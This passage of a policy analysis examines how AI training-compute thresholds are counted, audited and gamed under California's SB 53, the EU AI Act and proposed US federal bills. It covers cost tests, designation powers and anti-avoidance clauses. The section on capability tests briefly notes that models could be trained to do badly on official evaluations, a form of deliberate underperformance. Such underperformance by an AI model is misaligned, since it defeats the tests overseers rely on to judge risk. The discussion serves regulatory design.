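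The margin is also smaller than the average gap between the two methods. If one method gives 8×10^24 and the other gives 1.12×10^25, a developer that may choose its method has an obvious reason to pick the first. A developer with its own logs should usually get closer results from the two methods than an outsider can, so a large unexplained gap in its figures is a reason to ask questions.

Breaking the total into items can reduce the error. Suppose each of the example model's three components is uncertain by 30 per cent: 4.5×10^24 FLOP of pre-training, 2×10^24 of reinforcement learning and 4×10^24 of synthetic data. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel out:

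√(1.35² + 0.6² + 1.2²) × 10^24 ≈ 1.9×10^24

That is 18 per cent of the total. But if the developer used the same mistaken utilisation figure for all three, the errors do not cancel and the total error stays at 30 per cent.

A regulator could deal with close cases by asking for a better estimate instead of imposing the full duties. Developers reporting between 7.7×10^24 and 10^25 would have to submit both calculations and explain any difference. This is an inference, and the guidelines contain no such rule. Only a few developers would have extra work.

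Measurement error matters much less than the choice of boundary. The 30 per cent margin can change a total by a factor of 1.3, while the choice between the parameter-update test and the whole-project test changes the example model's total by a factor of 37.

### Records, auditors and whistleblowers

Outside auditors have checked companies' emissions reports for years, and they offer two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they ask questions, look for implausible figures, and state that they found no sign of a serious error. For reasonable assurance, they test the underlying records and controls and give an opinion that the figures are fairly stated. California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, provides for limited assurance of scope 1 and 2 emissions at first and reasonable assurance from 2030.

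The EU's emissions trading system is stricter, because companies must surrender an allowance for every tonne they emit. An accredited verifier checks each installation's report every year and treats errors above 5 per cent of emissions as material, or above 2 per cent for the largest installations. Operators also need an approved monitoring plan, so most disputes about method happen before anyone knows the emissions total.

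A compute regulator could copy that last feature fairly easily by having developers file their counting methods before a large run, including how they would treat rollouts, purchased data and abandoned branches. Developers couldn't then choose whichever method gave the lowest total. Greater precision would help less, because even with a 5 per cent margin, the example model's 1.05×10^25 FLOP could be as low as 9.98×10^24, just below 10^25.

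For limited assurance of a compute figure, an auditor might compare the two estimates and read the itemised list that Casper and colleagues want developers to keep. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also select jobs from the log of the software that schedules work on the chips, match them to cloud invoices, and recalculate their compute.

Checking that a developer has declared all its runs is harder, and Erben and colleagues treat it as a separate problem. One approach is to account for all of the developer's chip time. A developer with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If training, experiments, serving customers and idle time add up to 5 million, the auditor should ask about the other 2.2 million. At 4×10^14 operations per second per chip, those hours could account for 3.2×10^24 FLOP, enough to move many models across the EU's upper threshold. This check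 works only if the auditor knows about every cluster the developer uses, so Erben and colleagues also consider monitoring large clusters directly.

An auditor can't tell from chip records alone, even complete ones, whether the developer put a job in the right category. A log may show that a model generated two trillion tokens, but not whether they later became training data. For each dataset, the auditor would also need a record showing which model generated it, how many samples the developer discarded, and which runs used the rest.

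Auditors can also miss problems or have an incentive to overlook them. An auditor certified the biofuel producer in the United Arab Emirates that Germany's regulator strongly suspected did not exist. California has begun to address who audits AI. According to its Governor, one recently signed law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and another, SB 813, establishes a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety.

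Those laws partly reverse an earlier retreat from mandatory audits. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators responded to opponents of SB 53 by dropping its requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They kept its protections for whistleblowers who report certain risks or breaches of the law.

Whistleblowers are particularly useful for detecting misclassification, because an employee may know that a dataset labelled public was private when the developer used it. But SB 53 itself protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may not include the engineer who prepared the dataset. California's general whistleblower law could still apply to that engineer. A law that depends on honest counting would work better if it protected anyone who helps produce the count.

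### Cost and spending tests

Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for cost and compute. The cost threshold mainly helps with purchased inputs, because an auditor can check the invoice.

A law's coverage depends on whether a model must exceed both the compute and money thresholds or just one. At the rental price used earlier, the example project's 2.4×10^26 FLOP would cost about $330 million, although the student's own training used only 6.5×10^24 FLOP. A law that covers projects above $100 million *or* models above 10^26 FLOP would cover the project, but a law that requires both and counts only the student's own training would not. Legislators often add a money test to narrow a law. For example, the California Assembly first added a revenue test to SB 53's compute threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

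A fixed cost threshold also exempts larger and larger models as chips get cheaper. At that rental price, $100 million buys 7.2×10^25 FLOP, and if the price halves, it buys 1.44×10^26. A fixed compute threshold instead covers developers with smaller and smaller budgets as prices fall. Applying a cost threshold to developers that own their chips requires someone to set a notional price, since they have no rental invoice.

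*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the developer as a whole, with its total spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Like a company-wide count of research compute, this rule avoids the need to assign experiments to particular models. A developer also can't escape it by dividing its compute among several models, or by training a strong teacher model and releasing only a student model distilled from it.

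A threshold based on a company's total spending doesn't identify which of its models are dangerous, and it can miss a capable developer that spends relatively little. By Denain and Wu's figures, a high enough threshold would cover OpenAI but leave out Z.ai and MiniMax.

The table applies three hypothetical tests to four models. One developer spends $2 billion a year on AI, and the other is a start-up that spends $50 million.

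| Model | Own training above 10^25 FLOP | Project cost above $100 million | Developer's AI spending above $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example student, from the large developer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Identical student, from the start-up with a downloaded teacher | No | No | No |
| Weak phone assistant, from the large developer | No | No | Yes |
| Model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, from the start-up | Yes | No | No |

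The first two models are equally capable, but none of the three tests covers both. The money tests treat them differently because only one developer paid to train the teacher.

A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would combine six measures of a company's scale, including $500 million in yearly AI research spending, training above 10^26 FLOP and 500 employees working on AI. A company would find it harder to stay under all six than under one, but each measure raises its own dispute about what to count. For example, a company could hire contractors instead of a 501st employee, as French firms might at the 50-employee threshold.

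*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at the governor's request before SB 53 passed, was sceptical of generic developer-level tests. It preferred compute to other cost-based measures, but recommended combining it with other metrics for most purposes. This advice fits a law with several kinds of duty, because a company-wide total suits duties such as protecting whistleblowers or securing data centres, while a safety test has to concern a particular model.

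### Testing capability directly

A capability test would treat the two identical students in the table alike. Under the ballot initiative, a new seven-member commission would define a capability threshold, and a company would have to exceed it as well as meet the tests of scale, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office.

The main drawback, as with measuring changes in a modified model's behaviour, is that nobody knows the result until the model exists. Erben and colleagues would have developers notify the regulator much earlier, when they commit money to a training run. They consider training compute the best proxy available before deployment, and find that the alternatives do worse on the qualities a regulator needs.

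Capability tests also have boundaries, because someone has to choose the tasks, the score that counts as dangerous, and how much inference the model may use. A developer could train a model to do badly on the official tasks, or stop improving it just below the dangerous score. If the regulator keeps the tasks secret to prevent this, honest developers can't tell in advance whether the law will cover them.

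The European Commission has been cautious for partly the same reasons. It calls training compute an imperfect proxy but "the most suitable approach at present" for identifying general-purpose models, and says it may use benchmarks later. It also wants any criterion to be relatively easy for smaller companies to apply.

If compute serves only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, the threshold can be fairly low, since crossing it would only lead to a test. But a low threshold works badly if the tests are expensive, or if so many models need them that the regulator can't review the results.

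### Presumptions and designation

The EU's upper threshold is a presumption, so the Commission can correct errors on either side of it. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it exceptionally doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

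When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, which include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. The act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Inference after release can therefore affect a model's status through the number of users, even though its compute is not counted.

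The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, also allows exceptions in both directions. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech. Its training compute is ten times the threshold and it produces text, but it isn't a general-purpose model if it can do little else. In exceptional cases, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

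Designation is the most direct remedy for a strong student model. If a developer used an existing teacher to make a model that counts as 9×10^24 FLOP but performs like one trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, the Commission could designate it without proving that the developer had miscounted. The Commission could also use this power if two companies each stayed below their own threshold but together built a model above it.

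But the Commission can use this power only if it learns about the model, and developers below the threshold don't have to notify it. A widely used model would attract attention, but the Commission might not hear about one that a few customers used for hacking. The Commission also needs enough expert staff to make decisions that survive a challenge in court.

Developers also lose some certainty. One that trains a model with 6×10^24 FLOP can't be sure which duties it will have, because the Commission might designate the model later. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its reasons for each designation, which would show developers roughly what it looks for.

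The right to rebut could make a wide boundary rule more acceptable. Attributing all of the teacher's compute to a weak phone model would put it above California's threshold, but if crossing the threshold created only a presumption, the developer could submit test results and ask for an exemption. The developer would bear the cost of proving that the model was weak. This argument is an inference, and neither California nor the EU has combined full attribution with a right to rebut.

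### Borrowing from tax law

Many countries have general anti-avoidance rules to deal with taxpayers who follow the wording of a tax rule but defeat its purpose. Under the United Kingdom's version, in force since 2013, the tax authority can cancel the advantage of an arrangement if gaining it was a main purpose and nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. An independent panel gives its opinion first. A 2016 EU directive has a similar rule for company taxes, with an exception for arrangements that have valid commercial reasons.

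A compute law could include a clause of this kind. The regulator would ignore any step whose main purpose was to lower the count and recalculate the total without it. No current threshold law has such a general clause as a central part of its counting rule, so how it would work is an inference from tax:

| What the developer does | Other reason for doing it | Would the clause apply? |
|---|---|---|
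| Puts a private dataset on an obscure web page just before reporting | Hardly any | Yes |
| Trains 39 trivial students to dilute a teacher's compute | None | Yes |
| Has an affiliate order millions of answers as a "customer" | Hardly any | Yes |
| Distils a student from an existing teacher | It costs less than half as much as direct training | Probably not |
| Trains a smaller model | It really uses less compute | No |

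The clause would therefore deal with contrived steps that legislators can't list in advance. It would do little about distillation, which probably matters more, so a regulator that wants to count the teacher model's compute has to say so in the boundary rule.

It would also make the law less predictable. A compute regulator would have to decide what the developer would otherwise have trained, which is harder to establish than the tax a person would otherwise have paid. Advance rulings would help honest developers, because a company planning an unusual partnership could get a binding answer from the regulator before spending money on it. However, companies in a fast-moving field may not want to wait for a ruling.

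### Revising the rule on a schedule

Better algorithms and new training methods will make any count less accurate over time. The growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 has shown that regulators may need to change which operations count as well as the threshold itself.

The European Commission can amend the thresholds through secondary legislation and rewrite its guidelines, so the EU doesn't need to pass a new act. The Commission can move quickly. Between April and July 2025, it raised its lower threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP after deciding that the small academic models among its examples didn't represent the models the act should cover.

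In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions, and the legislature has to pass them. This gives developers more certainty, but gaps take longer to close. The department accepted public comments for its first report only until the end of May 2026, six months before Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Even with yearly reports, important evidence can therefore be considered a year late.

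Frequent revision also burdens developers, since a large model can take many months to plan and train. A regulator could apply each new rule only to runs that start after it takes effect. But if it announced the change long in advance, developers could start runs early so that the old rule applied to them.

### The dispute over scope in the United States

American debate in 2026 focused on where to set the threshold and which companies to cover. In June, Anthropic called for governments to have the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would cover large developers' models at or above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold.

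24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he also argued on 30 November that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

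The point about costs is correct but limited. At the earlier rental price, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^27 about $1.4 billion, so compliance costs of $2 million per model would add 14 per cent to the cost of the smaller run and about 0.1 per cent to the larger. Kumar and Manning forecast many more models above 10^25, which also supports the word "eventually", and Cursor's Composer 2 may already be above that level.

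But the comparison with 10^27 is less convincing. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26, a threshold of 10^25 is within a factor of ten of many leading models, rather than a hundred times below them. A bill that covers only large developers would also exempt a small company, however much compute its model used. How many firms the bill would eventually cover depends mostly on how it defines "large" and whether that cutoff rises as the industry grows.

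Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A bill with a low threshold can therefore cover many models and still give the government little power over them.

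Hashim preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that ties duties to the developer's size. An early draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The version introduced in July would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). One sponsor said it focused on only a "handful of companies".

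By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act, which Representative Trahan outlined in November, adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that can train its own successors. A company could research such AI internally through many small experiments, so counting the compute used for each released model would reveal little about that work.

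The counting rule can matter as much as a tenfold change in the threshold. Under the Commission's counting rule, the example student is above a 10^25 threshold and far below a 10^26 one. California could bring it into scope by adopting the lower threshold with that rule, or by keeping 10^26 and counting the teacher in full. If California instead combined the lower threshold with the parameter-update test, the student would stay out of scope. Neither side of the American argument seems to have paid much attention to how the threshold and the counting rule interact.

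California's November review relies less on a single entry threshold, because its baseline standards would apply to all AI companies. The governor's office says that independent testing would continue throughout training, development and deployment, and that companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could also cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. If the baseline standards did apply to every company, a developer would have some duties however its compute was counted. But the state would still have to decide which models were powerful enough to need the closest oversight, and testing every small company's model at every stage would be a heavy burden.

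A cap on AI-led research would raise the questions about experiments again, because the state would have to measure research compute across a whole company and distinguish AI-led work from work led by people. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement the recommendations, so legislators may have to settle some of these questions soon.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published eight days before the review, takes a more gradual approach. It presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, with companies designing and disclosing their own safety practices while the government builds the ability to check their claims. The report treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main early decisions. It recommends strengthening California's capacity to evaluate models,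 ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that automates AI research. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report and co-author of the spending proposal, now works at OpenAI. They did the work before moving, and the recommendations would increase scrutiny of both companies.

Federal and state definitions may eventually converge. The California Department of Technology must align its recommended definitions with any that federal law adopts, to the extent that this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted a 10^25 threshold, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same number for California. But a model's compute count would be the same under both laws only if California also adopted the federal rule on what to include.
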